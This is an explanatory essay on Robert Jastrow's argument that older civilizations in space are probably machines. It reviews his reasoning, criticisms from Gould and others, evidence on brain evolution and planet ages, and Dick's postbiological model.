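# Robert Jastrow's argument that older civilizations in space are machines

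## Who Robert Jastrow was and what he argued

Robert Jastrow (1925–2008) was an American physicist, NASA scientist and popular author who argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that most intelligent life in the universe is probably no longer biological. He expected computers to overtake the human brain and become the next intelligent species on Earth. He reasoned that most planets are much older than Earth, so if life is common in space, its most advanced forms should have made the same change long ago. A civilization is postbiological if its dominant minds are machines, whether engineers designed them or copied them from living brains.

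Jastrow trained as a nuclear physicist at Columbia University and joined the newly formed NASA in the autumn of 1958. He chaired its working group on lunar exploration, and in 1961 he founded the Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, which he ran for twenty years, according to NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008). He was also a prolific popularizer of science. In the obituary *Robert Jastrow*, Arking (2008) counted a dozen books and more than a hundred television appearances, and recalled Jastrow's belief that scientists have a duty to share their findings with the public that pays for them. The argument about machines belongs to this popular work. Jastrow used computers every day, but his research was in physics and space science, and he wrote about brains and evolution as a well-read outsider.

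### The search for other civilizations

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, consists mainly of looking for artificial radio or light signals from other civilizations. In 1959 the physicist Philip Morrison co-wrote a paper on how to communicate with life elsewhere. In NASA's *Life Beyond Earth*, the host of a NASA symposium called it perhaps the first scientifically valid paper on the subject. Radio astronomy had made the idea practical. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out in the magazine *Cosmic Search* that radio telescopes can be used to search for extremely distant civilizations even if they are no more advanced than ours.

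Most SETI researchers expected extraterrestrials to be more advanced than humans. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the best-known later statement of the postbiological idea, Dick (2003) observed that researchers had often concluded that extraterrestrials must be older and wiser than humans, yet still pictured them with technology much like ours. Dick, a historian of astronomy, thought they did this for a practical reason, since astronomers can only search with the instruments they have. Jastrow agreed that extraterrestrials would be older than humans, but he did not think they would be anything like us.

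To estimate how many technological civilizations exist in the galaxy now, astronomers use the Drake equation, a product of seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of those stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each system. fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence emerges, and fc is the fraction of those that develop a technological civilization. L is the number of years such a civilization lasts.

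Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new civilizations per year. If that number is one, N equals L. For example, if each civilization lasts 10,000 years, the galaxy holds about 10,000 of them at any moment. Astronomers know less about L than about any other factor. Dick reports that Sagan, Frank Drake and others generally put it around a million years, and that even some pessimists thought 10,000 not unlikely. Our own civilization, the one known case, shows only that L is at least 100 years, counting from the start of radio.

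Jastrow's argument depends on how long civilizations last, because he reasoned from the age of planets, and an old planet need not have an old civilization. If technological societies usually die after 10,000 years, a planet five billion years older than Earth probably has no technological society today, even if it once did. The Drake equation counts both biological and machine civilizations in N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy.

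The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that old civilizations are common and the lack of any sign of them. It dates to 1950, and Michael Hart and Frank Tipler developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. They reasoned that a species with space travel should be able to colonize the galaxy in a few million years, so extraterrestrials would already be here if they existed. Since they are not here, Hart and Tipler concluded that they do not exist. Tipler supposed that self-reproducing machines would do the colonizing, though under the control of a biological species. The paradox is a problem for anyone who believes that civilizations are common, and a bigger one for Jastrow, because he gave the typical civilization a head start of a billion years or more, hundreds of times longer than the colonization is supposed to take.

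### The argument step by step

The most compact version is an essay of 1978 for the magazine Time, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*. Jastrow wrote it for general readers and did not number his steps, but with some help from his later book *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) they can go in this order:

1. (Earth) Intelligence has grown through the history of life, and humans are unlikely to be its last stage.
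2. (Earth) The human brain has stopped growing, while computers keep improving.
3. (Earth) A more intelligent successor to humans will follow, and it will probably consist of silicon.
4. (Cosmos) Most planets are billions of years older than Earth.
5. (Cosmos) Therefore intelligent life elsewhere, if life is common, has long since passed through the stage that humans are about to enter.

For step 1, Jastrow relied on fossils. He saw in them "a seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence in the higher animals", according to a passage from the 1981 book quoted in a critical review in The New York Review of Books. For step 2, he wrote in the Time essay that the brain has kept the same gross size for 100,000 years, and a skull of fixed size can hold only so much wiring, whereas he saw no natural limit to computers. Step 3 combines the first two. If intelligence is going to keep growing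 and the brain cannot, the growth has to happen in something else, and "only a carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would insist on a successor of flesh and blood.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 3 to step 5. Steps 1 to 3 describe only Earth. To apply them to other planets, Jastrow had to assume that evolution elsewhere follows the same course, and he did not defend that assumption in the essay. One sentence gives the time the new species will need to evolve on Earth, and the next discusses the rest of the universe. Robert Freitas, writing about the same possibility at the same time, was more careful. In *Xenology* (1979), a long survey of what alien life might be like, he expected machines to evolve vastly faster than living things and thought that many alien races would build them. But he added that advanced civilizations need not all be robotic, because a cultural taboo, a shortage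 of minerals, or something in the species' own biology might hold machines back.

Jastrow's stated condition is that life is common, but his conclusion is about intelligent life. These are separate factors in the Drake equation (fl and fi), and life could be everywhere yet almost never become intelligent. Step 1, the inexorable trend toward intelligence, would link the two. If step 1 is wrong, Jastrow loses a reason to expect a successor to humans on Earth, and he also loses his reason to expect that older planets ever had intelligent life that machines could have succeeded.

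By contrast, the argument can still hold if its timing is very wrong. Jastrow gave two quite different schedules in the same essay. He expected computers to begin to match the brain in the 1990s, and he also wrote that the new species would take about a million years to evolve. The difference hardly matters for step 5, since a million years is 0.1 percent of a billion. Jastrow could be wrong by a factor of a hundred about when the change comes and still be right about the older planets, provided that it comes at all and that somebody survives to go through it.

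### How the argument developed

Two books published in 1966 had put machines among the inhabitants of other worlds before Jastrow did. They were *Intelligence in the Universe*, by Roger MacGowan of the US Army Missile Command and the space writer Frederick Ordway, and *Intelligent Life in the Universe*, by the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, who turned to artificial intelligence in the last chapter. Malamud (1967), in *Is anybody out there?*, a joint review for Physics Today, found the books so alike that he used a single outline for both. They move from the stars and planets to the origin of life, the evolution of thinking beings, and the possibilities of thinking automata. Both then estimate how widespread thinking beings might be, including automatic minds as well as biological ones. MacGowan and Ordway treated the thinking process much more fully. When Dick later listed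 people who had broached the postbiological idea before him, he began with MacGowan and Ordway and did not mention Jastrow.

The first of Jastrow's own four texts, *Until the Sun Dies* (1977), seems to discuss evolution and extraterrestrial life but not machines. In his review *After the Big Bang*, the Dartmouth physicist Mook (1978) wrote that the book begins with the origin of the universe, continues through biological evolution, and then turns to the prospects for life beyond Earth, including the results from the two Viking landers on Mars. A pastor who reviewed the book in *Kant, Jastrow, and the Theologians*, published in The Outlook, wrote mostly about Jastrow's agnosticism and faith in science, and mentioned only in passing his hope of meeting intelligent beings on a planet of a distant star. Neither reviewer mentions computers, but both reviews are short and one is mainly about religion,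 so the closing chapters may still contain a passage about them. On this evidence, the part of the argument about machines comes from the 1978 essay and the 1981 book.

The Time essay already contains all the elements of Jastrow's later argument. He began with a partnership in which machines supply the reasoning power and people supply the intuition. He cited John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth and a pioneer of computer use, who thought that humans and computers would settle into a lasting symbiosis, each unable to survive without the other. Jastrow disagreed, writing, "The partnership will not last very long." He then argued that because the highest form of life on Earth a billion years ago was a worm, the inhabitants of older solar systems must differ from us as much as we differ from worms. He ended by hoping that a reply to our television broadcasts would arrive within about twenty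 years.

He was a little more tentative in an interview with Penthouse the same year. Afflictor's blog post *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging ...* quotes parts of it. Jastrow doubted that advanced beings on other planets, "if they exist", would still have carbon-based brains inside shells of bone. "Silicon, I think, is the answer," he said. But he also allowed that biological and nonbiological minds might form a union, and that such unions might exist on other planets now, which is close to the view of Kemeny's he had rejected in Time.

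*The Enchanted Loom* was the third volume of a trilogy that began with *Red Giants and White Dwarfs* and continued with *Until the Sun Dies*. Most of it is about the evolution of the brain. The part on machines comes at the end and runs to fewer than thirty pages, according to the reviewer in The New York Review of Books. The book adds a biological model for the succession from humans to machines. In extracts collected by a reader at an Indian university, Jastrow describes how mammals kept the old reptile brain, with its instincts for food, sex and flight, and grew a new brain around it. He expected the next stage to work the same way, with a "still newer and greater brain" joining the human cortex and directing behavior together with it. The older civilizations in the book have already gone through this. Kirkus Reviews summarized the prospect as humans and machines together seeking contact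 with wiser societies that have achieved their own union of the two.

Near the end, Jastrow went further and imagined a scientist who moves the contents of his mind into a computer and lives on there. He wrote that this "must be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe," in a passage that Roszak (2000) quotes at length in *From Satori to Silicon Valley*.

Jastrow left at least three accounts of what the older civilizations are: machines that replaced their makers, living brains with machines attached, and minds that moved out of their bodies. He can call the first and third postbiological, but a lasting partnership between brains and machines is postbiological only if the machines dominate it. If the living half still matters as much as the machine half, brains have not really given way to machines.

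In the introduction to *Journey to the Stars* (1989), Jastrow left out the machines and argued from age alone. He took the universe to be 15 billion years old and the Earth only four and a half billion, so he reasoned that intelligent life elsewhere should on average be at least a billion years ahead of us. He also addressed a possibility he had ignored in *Time*, that life on many planets may be behind life on Earth. Life a billion years behind us would be at the level of the worm and could not cross space. Visitors from another star would therefore almost certainly come from the older group, and they would be so strange that "we may not recognize them as living creatures when we see them." He used this to cast doubt on UFO reports, because the crews they describe nearly always have four limbs and a talking head.

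This argument is more modest and safer. It does not need steps 2 and 3, so a reader who thinks that computers will never match the brain can still accept it. But it also shows that the age of planets, by itself, establishes only that the others are probably very different from us, not what they are made of. One passage in the introduction even suggests that they could be biological. Jastrow describes astronomers who note that the human brain has doubled in size in the last million years and infer that beings a billion years ahead may have enormous brainpower. These astronomers are predicting bigger biological brains. In 1978, however, Jastrow had called human evolution "a nearly finished chapter", and his whole case for silicon depended on that claim.

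## From growing brains to thinking machines

Jastrow's forecast for Earth rests on a comparison of two histories, hundreds of millions of years of brains and about thirty years of computers.

### The growth of the brain

*The Enchanted Loom* traces the brain back to the first fishes. In the Indian reader's extracts, Jastrow describes a fish brain with three compartments: smell at the front, vision in the middle, and balance and coordination at the rear. Reptiles inherited this plan, along with a command post between the first two compartments that compared signals from the senses and chose a course of action. Early mammals were active at night, so their smell compartment expanded, and its two swellings became the cerebral hemispheres. When the ruling reptiles disappeared and mammals became active by day, new circuits for vision developed in the hemispheres too. In humans, the hemispheres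 grew until they completely covered the old reptile brain.

Jastrow used this layering as his model for the brain that would follow ours. It closely resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, which divided the human brain into reptilian, early mammalian and late mammalian parts. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* calls that theory outdated and inaccurate. *Art therapy and neuroscience* explains that reptiles already have counterparts of the regions MacLean credited to mammals, though their size and proportion differ. Evolution enlarged existing parts instead of adding new brains, so a silicon brain would not be the next in a series.

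Jastrow's claim that the human brain is no longer growing has better support. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins (members of the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line) had brains of about 350 milliliters. *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 milliliters in the late Paleolithic, and the brain has shrunk a little since.

But this doesn't mean that human evolution is nearly finished. The 100,000 years without growth that Jastrow cited are less than 2 percent of the seven million years in which the brain grew fourfold, and growth also paused for long periods earlier in that history, according to the same survey. The skull grew along with the brain, so its size isn't fixed over such periods. Jastrow could have made his argument with the weaker claim that brains change far more slowly than computers, which is hard to dispute.

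### The growth of the computer

In Time, Jastrow wrote that computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. At that rate, power doubles about every 2.4 years, and the computers of 1994, after six tenfold increases, would be a million times as powerful as the first ones. He expected silicon to begin to match the brain's compactness and reasoning power around then.

Jastrow used slightly different numbers in the Penthouse interview that Afflictor reposted. There he put the growth at tenfold every seven years from 1950, which comes to about 14 million times by 2000, and he expected the human and computer curves to cross by then. He said the first machines to reach that point would resemble a new Ph.D., "very strong, very narrow, with no human wisdom".

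Jastrow knew readers would object that computers, whatever their speed and memory, lack drives and emotions. He replied that programmers could supply drives where they were useful. His example was Arthur Samuel, who taught two IBM computers to play checkers against each other. They learned slowly until Samuel programmed them to try harder and look further ahead when they were losing. After that, Jastrow reported, they learned quickly, and one beat Samuel and then a champion who had not lost to a human in eight years.

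The essay's two schedules are hard to reconcile, however. Jastrow took the million years for the new species from the history of life, yet he expected computers to be "an emergent form of life" in about 15 years, or around 1993. Perhaps he meant that silicon life would appear in the 1990s and then mature slowly, but it is hard to see why it would mature as slowly as animals evolve if engineers were improving it every few years. At his own rate, a million years would contain 125,000 tenfold increases, which no physical machine could achieve.

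Jastrow was mixing biological evolution with engineering. If machines evolve as animals do, fossils may be evidence about their future, but the change will be slow. Change can be fast if engineers build the machines, but then it is unclear why the fossils matter.

### Uploading and Roszak's criticism

Besides a new silicon species, Jastrow predicted uploading, in which the contents of a living brain are copied into a computer that then carries on the mind. In the passage Roszak quotes, Jastrow reasons that because "mind is the essence of being", a scientist who did this would himself have entered the computer, not just a record of him, and could live forever.

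A species might hesitate to build its own replacement, but uploading gives its members a much better reason to become machines, since many of them would presumably like to avoid dying. Uploading is also more technically demanding than building an intelligent machine without copying anyone's brain, because it requires reading a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce the person.

Roszak objected to the premise, which he summed up as "Delete the body and identity remains intact." He traced it through Descartes back to Plato and Pythagoras, who had also ranked pure thought above the body. He thought the technical forecast expressed an old religious wish to escape the body and death. He may well be right about the motive, but people could still succeed in building such a machine even if they wanted it for bad reasons.

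His point about the body is harder to dismiss and has some support from biology. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that thinking cannot be separated from how an animal senses and moves. They describe a standard test of whether infants understand that a hidden object still exists. A baby who fails it may pass when experimenters attach weights to its arms or stand it upright, which suggests that the test measures more than an idea stored in the brain. Barton and Barrett were writing about animal minds, not uploading, but if they are right, a copy of the brain alone would leave out part of the mind. An uploader could respond by simulating the body too, and Roszak notes that the physicist Frank Tipler proposed this.

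The question of identity matters less to Jastrow's argument about the universe than Roszak's criticism suggests. If the scientist dies and the computer holds only a copy of him, he has not become immortal, but there is now a thinking machine, and a society of such copies would still be postbiological.

### Gould's review

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed *The Enchanted Loom* in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, was quite friendly to its forecast about machines. He thought it "not inconceivable" that wit, wisdom and insight require only a vast increase in the number and connectivity of circuits. Adding more of the same can produce a change in kind, he argued, and he gave the example of water, which is not half boiling at 50 degrees Celsius. A vacuum-tube computer equal to the brain of an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, would have been several times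 larger than New York, but silicon chips removed the obstacle of size. Gould did not accept everything Jastrow wrote about merging mind and machine, but he found the forecast "conceivably correct in outline".

He rejected the other part, in which thinking machines complete a trend that began with the origin of life. He argued that even if such a trend existed, we could not use it to predict what machines will do. Animals evolve because they reproduce with errors and natural selection preserves some of the results. "Computers do not breed," so the direction of biological evolution does not apply to industry.

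Jastrow gave a reply of sorts in the Penthouse interview, saying that people take care of computers' reproduction for them. But this concedes the point, because if engineers choose which machines to build next, the direction depends on what engineers want. A forecast then needs some reason to think that they will keep wanting more intelligence. Steven Dick later offered one with his Intelligence Principle, the assumption that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so.

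Gould also denied that the trend exists. Most multicellular creatures are insects, which have thrived without becoming more intelligent, and each human gut contains more *E. coli* bacteria than there are people on Earth. Life, he wrote, is "a ramifying bush with millions of branches, not a ladder". Evolution looks like Jastrow's ladder only if one follows just the branch that leads to humans, and the branches leading to aardvarks and artichokes are just as long.

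Gould did not see steady progress even in the human branch. For five-sixths of life's history there were only bacteria and blue-green algae, which looked much the same at the end as at the beginning. Jastrow had to call this period three billion years of "invisible progress". Gould thought accidents decided much of what followed. Primates could have died out in the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, and then nobody would describe intelligence as the goal of evolution.

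Gould also complained of a long list of factual errors and oversimplified stories. Jastrow had written that the monkey's story was complete 30 million years ago while the ape went on evolving. Gould answered that there are more than a hundred species of monkey and only about five of ape, and that the small talapoin monkey has a larger brain relative to its body than any ape. He suspected a religious motive because Jastrow had asked whether a history with such a clear direction could really be undirected.

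Gould ended by describing the arrival of thinking machines as a break in the history of life. He borrowed the historian Bruce Mazlish's idea that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each taken away a reason for humans to feel special, and that computers might take away the last one, the belief that our mental power is unique. So Gould and Jastrow largely agreed about what computers might do, but disagreed about whether the fossil record gives any reason to expect it.

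### Does intelligence keep evolving?

Biologists can now measure the trend that Gould and Jastrow argued about. In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) used brain and body masses from 1,504 mammals to look for a long-term rise in brain size after allowing for body size. They found one in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and primates. This supports Gould, because a trend found in only three orders of mammals is not a general law of life.

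Among primates, however, the trend is strong. Relative brain size rose for more than 55 million years, and on the branch leading to humans it changed 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 hominin skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* and found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in more recent ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes a much less even rise, so the details are still disputed. Still, Jastrow's account fits our own ancestors better than Gould allowed.

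The astrobiologist Lineweaver (2007) argued in *Paleontological Tests* that a trend towards bigger brains among our ancestors is not evidence that the same trend would occur on other planets. The usual evidence is a graph of the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain weight with the weight expected for its body weight. Humans score highest, and our ancestors' scores rise over time towards ours. Lineweaver imagined an elephant drawing a similar graph of nose length. Elephants have the longest noses, so their ancestors' noses must have grown, but nobody concludes that evolution favors long noses everywhere. Any species that picks its own most extreme feature and traces it back through its ancestors will find a trend.

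Dolphins and birds are a better argument for Jastrow, since their brains grew after their ancestors split from ours. Lineweaver replied that these lineages are less separate than they look, because dolphins and humans had a common ancestor about 85 million years ago that already had a head, a small brain and the genes for modifying both. Life on another planet would share none of this. He added that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years but have not developed the kind of intelligence that SETI can detect, which is the ability to build a radio telescope.

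Newer research strengthens the case for separate origins of intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports on studies of developing brains in chickens, mice and geckos. The circuits behind complex behavior in birds and mammals look alike, but they form at different times, in different regions and partly from different cells, so the two groups probably evolved them independently. Mice, chickens and humans do share some inherited stretches of DNA that influence these regions. Octopuses also use tools, navigate and solve problems, though their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, according to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*.

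Barton and Barrett warn against treating all of these animals as examples of one thing called intelligence. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and being able to open a jar does not mean it thinks the way a crow or a person does. Flexible, clever behavior has evolved several times on Earth, but technology only once, as far as anyone knows.

An event that happened only once was not necessarily improbable. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge an influential argument that it was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, because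 it depends on one or more very unlikely "hard steps", and that humans were lucky.

Mills and colleagues offer another reason for the delay. The air has held enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 9 percent of Earth's history, so we could hardly have arrived much sooner. They also suggest why human-like intelligence might look unique even if it isn't unlikely. It may have evolved more than once among our relatives, and our own species may then have taken over the niche and driven the others to extinction. They do not claim that they have falsified the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

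This helps Jastrow only a little. If humans have prevented other species from following them, that could explain why no other species is building radio telescopes today. It cannot explain why none seems to have done so earlier in the 400 million years during which there was enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues reply that an industrial civilization in the distant past might have left no recognizable trace, but that is only a reason for caution, since there is no evidence that one existed.

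Other recent work attributes the difficulty to language. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that life must pass through two especially narrow bottlenecks on the way to advanced technology, the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. At each, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so both have to develop together. They conjecture that only a small fraction of life ever gets through. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from timing alone. Humans arrived near the end of the period in which Earth can support them, which is weak evidence that life seldom becomes intelligent. This work doesn't settle the matter, but it greatly weakens the case for Jastrow's "seemingly inexorable" trend. Evolution often produces clever animals, but there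 is no good evidence that they usually go on to build computers.

### What is left of the forecast

If Gould is right, Jastrow can no longer argue from the history of life that old planets should have intelligent inhabitants. He can keep his forecast about machines, because it does not depend on the fossil record. Engineers can improve a computer many times within one human generation, while a brain that evolves by natural selection barely changes. The same would be true of any living species that builds computers and keeps improving them. So if older technological civilizations exist, machines may well have overtaken the brains of their builders.

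Jastrow's date for computers to match the brain on Earth was too early. Predicting that date requires both a growth rate and an estimate of how far behind computers are at the start, and Jastrow's essay does not estimate the gap. At his rate, computers would improve only a hundredfold between 1978 and 1994, so he was in effect assuming that the machines of 1978 were already within a factor of about a hundred of the brain. At the same rate, closing a millionfold gap would take 48 years, until 2026. The roboticist Hans Moravec was less impressed with the computers of the day, and in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) described them as "still much stupider than people in most areas". Twenty years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected hardware equal to the brain to be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

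The direction Jastrow predicted has held up much better. In late 2026, AI models hold fluent conversations, write software and prove mathematical theorems that human specialists had failed to prove. This is well beyond the narrow expertise of a new Ph.D., which Jastrow predicted for machines in 2000. He was about a generation early, but that hardly affects his argument about older planets. Machines have not yet succeeded humans. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, and people still decide which machines to build and supply them with electricity, much as in the partnership that Jastrow expected to be brief.

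## How old other civilizations would be, and how long they would stay biological

Jastrow needed other planets to be old to extend his forecast about Earth to the rest of the universe. In Time he stated as a fact that most of them are "not merely millions but billions of years older than the earth". Astronomers had not yet found any planets around other sunlike stars, so he presumably inferred this from the age of the universe. In 1989 he made the milder claim that most life elsewhere is either several billion years ahead of us or several billion years behind. Astronomers can now check both claims.

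### The ages of planets

Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, estimated when Earth-like planets formed from the build-up of metals, which in astronomy are all elements heavier than helium. The Big Bang made no metals, and stars produced them gradually, so the earliest stars had no material around them to form rocky planets. Too much metal also makes Earth-like planets less likely to survive, because metal-rich stars often have a giant planet that has moved inward and destroyed any small ones in its path. Lineweaver multiplied the chance that a star forms an Earth-like planet by the chance that no giant destroys it, and applied the result to the history of star formation. He found that Earth-like planets around sunlike stars are on average 6.4 billion years old, 1.8 billion years older than Earth, and that 74 ± 9 percent of them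 are older than Earth.

Jastrow was right that most planets are older, but he exaggerated the gap. About two-thirds of the planets in Lineweaver's distribution are between 3.3 and 9.3 billion years old. If the ages follow a bell curve of that width, only about 40 percent of planets are at least three billion years older or younger than Earth, so even the 1989 version is a little too strong. Jastrow's doubt that visitors would be within a few hundred million years of our level is better supported, since only about 7 percent of planets on the same curve are within 300 million years of Earth's age.

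Lineweaver had to make an assumption about how planet formation depends on metals, and other assumptions give younger planets. *Searching for Earth analogues around the nearest stars* (2007) found that half of the nearby Earth analogues could be younger than 2.5 to 3 billion years if, like giant planets, they form more often around metal-rich stars. Later surveys make this unlikely, because they showed that small planets depend on metals much less than giants do. Madau (2023), in *Beyond the Drake Equation*, accounted for this weaker dependence and used a history of star formation based on the Gaia satellite's catalogue of stars within about 326 light-years. He found that temperate rocky planets around K stars, which are somewhat smaller than the Sun and live longer, have a median age of 6.2 billion years, and that 77 percent of them are older than the solar system. This is the best estimate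 for our neighborhood, and it is close to Lineweaver's.

Data on individual planets are less decisive. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) explains that astronomers have to infer a star's age from indirect signs such as its rotation or magnetic activity. *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025), a catalogue of rocky planets in habitable zones, lists 46 host stars with age estimates. Only 22 are nominally older than Earth, but the error bars are large, and small stars are overrepresented because such planets are easiest to find around them.

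Jastrow was talking about the whole universe, where the average age of planets depends on whether one counts them as they are now or as a telescope would show them. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, calculated that rocky planets in the nearby universe have a mean age of 7.3 billion years around sunlike stars and 8.4 billion around red dwarfs. But light from distant galaxies left them long ago, so the planets we could in principle observe have a mean age of only 1.7 billion years. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, similarly estimated that the observable universe has around 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, of which only a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours. Jastrow's claim holds for our galaxy and its neighbors, where SETI mostly searches, but not for everything a telescope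 could see.

### From old planets to old civilizations

The age of a planet sets only an upper limit on the age of its civilization. Life has to start, become complex and develop technology, and each step takes time. Madau's model covers the early steps. If life takes about a billion years to appear, the median age of the biospheres near us is 5.7 billion years, compared with 6.2 billion for the planets. For worlds that have also gained an oxygen-rich atmosphere, the median drops to about the age of the solar system.

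To be older than ours, a civilization also has to survive long enough. Allen Tough, who edited *When SETI Succeeds* (2000), expected other civilizations to be older because most stars are older than the Sun and some civilizations may last a million years or more. He concluded only that the others are probably thousands of years ahead of us, and some perhaps millions.

In the same volume, Ray Norris estimated ages in the billions of years because he assumed that civilizations last as long as their stars. He also assumed that sunlike stars have formed steadily for ten billion years and that each needs five billion to produce a civilization, so civilizations have been appearing for five billion years. He gave their median age as 1.7 billion years. If civilizations appeared at a steady rate, the median would be 2.5 billion, half of the five-billion-year period. His figure matches the mean age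 if the rate rises steadily from zero. The error in the median matters much less than his assumption about how long civilizations last.

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, distinguished a civilization's total lifetime from its age when we detect it. They assumed that most civilizations are short-lived and a few last very long. The long-lived ones therefore make up a larger share of the civilizations that exist at any given moment than of all that ever exist. The paper compares them to thousand-year-old trees, which might be 1 percent of all the trees that ever grow in a forest but 10 percent of those standing today. In the paper's model, our first contact will probably be with an older civilization if the average lifetime could be more than about 2.7 times our present age. That threshold is less than 300 years if we count our age from the start of radio. The model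 therefore gives a reason to expect older civilizations without relying on old planets, but they might be only a few centuries older.

If civilizations are rare, they must last much longer than that to exist at the same time. *How Common Are Biological ETIs in the Galaxy* (2025) reports a calculation by Manuel Scherf and Helmut Lammer of the Austrian Academy of Sciences that another civilization would need to last at least 280,000 years to coexist with ours.

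### Dick's postbiological universe

In his 2003 paper, Dick argued from three premises: the oldest civilizations are several billion years old; technological civilizations last more than 100 years and probably much longer; and in the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

To support the first premise, Dick reasoned that the oldest sunlike stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago and that intelligence takes about five billion years to evolve. The first intelligent beings could then have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy. From other astronomers' estimates, he also concluded that the maximum age of a civilization is between 1.7 and 8 billion years, but the 1.7 billion is Norris's median, not a maximum.

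The third premise depends on Dick's Intelligence Principle, which holds that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved ..." Dick argued that a society that refused to improve its intelligence would endanger itself, because more intelligent competitors would win, as *Homo sapiens* had won against other hominins. He expected AI to matter more than genetic engineering, because the structure of the brain limits what genetic engineering can do.

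Dick counted a civilization's age from its invention of the electronic computer, which on Earth came at almost the same time as radio. He expected civilizations to be biological for their first 100 years, hybrids of living beings and machines until year 1,000, and postbiological after that. Since a civilization might last a billion years, he concluded that only one in a million is biological. The cosmologist Martin Rees made a similar argument in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015). He thought astronomers would almost certainly miss the "brief sliver of time" before a civilization's machines took over.

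Dick's argument is very close to Jastrow's. He used the same figure of 100,000 years for how long the human brain has gone unchanged. But his reference list does not include Jastrow, so the paper gives no evidence that his argument came from Jastrow's.

### Where "one in a million" comes from

Dick did not write out a formula, so the derivation and worked numbers here are this report's own. Suppose that technological civilizations appear at a steady rate and that each begins with a biological era of length T. A share s of them (the survival share) outlasts T and reaches a total lifetime L, while the others die at T. Of the survivors, a share q (the conversion share) becomes postbiological and the rest stay biological.

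The number of civilizations in a given state at any moment is the birth rate multiplied by the average time that a civilization spends in that state. This gives:

biological ∝ T + s(1 − q)(L − T)

postbiological ∝ sq(L − T)

The first line counts all the young civilizations, plus the old ones that never converted. With a lifetime of one billion years, the results are:

| Biological era (T) | Survival share (s) | Conversion share (q) | Biological share of all civilizations |
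|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 | 1 | one in a million |
| 1 million years | 1 | 1 | one in 1,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 100 | 1 | one in 10,000 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 | half |
| 1,000 years | 1 | 0.9 | one in ten |

The top row is Dick's result. If the change takes Jastrow's million years instead of Dick's thousand, machines still make up 99.9 percent of civilizations. Even heavy losses make little difference, since the two kinds become equally common only when one civilization in a million survives. The share of survivors that become machines matters far more. If a tenth of them stay biological, biological civilizations are 100,000 times as common as Dick thought.

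The gap in Jastrow's argument is that old planets give civilizations time to convert, but age alone doesn't show that they did. If biological and machine civilizations last equally long, the machine share of those older than T is q, whatever their age.

Unequal lifetimes would change this. If only one civilization in ten converts, but machine civilizations last a billion years and biological ones ten million, machines make up about 92 percent of the old civilizations and all of those older than ten million years. Dick gave some reasons to expect machines to last longer: they could repair and upgrade themselves, and they would tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. Longer machine lifetimes are a better argument for old machine civilizations than the age of planets, but the argument depends entirely on which kind of civilization lasts longer. If nine in ten convert, but machine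 civilizations last ten million years and biological ones a billion, machines make up only 8 percent.

### Would enough of them survive?

Over Dick's billion years, a civilization would face many natural disasters. He cited estimates that impacts that could make civilization collapse happen about every 300,000 years, and that mass extinctions like the one that killed the dinosaurs come tens of millions of years apart. He thought a civilization would have to overcome such disasters, or move partly into space, to last for billions of years. Norris calculated that supernovae and gamma-ray bursts should wipe out nearly all life on a planet every 200 million years. Since life on Earth has survived for four billion years, he concluded that either the calculation is wrong or we have been so lucky that we are probably alone in the galaxy.

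The radio astronomer Michael Garrett argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Great Filter That Makes Advanced Technical Civilisations Rare in the Universe?* (2024) that AI may destroy civilizations before they can settle securely on more than one planet. He suggested that a technological civilization typically lasts less than 200 years. If none lasted longer, Dick's postbiological civilizations would never appear.

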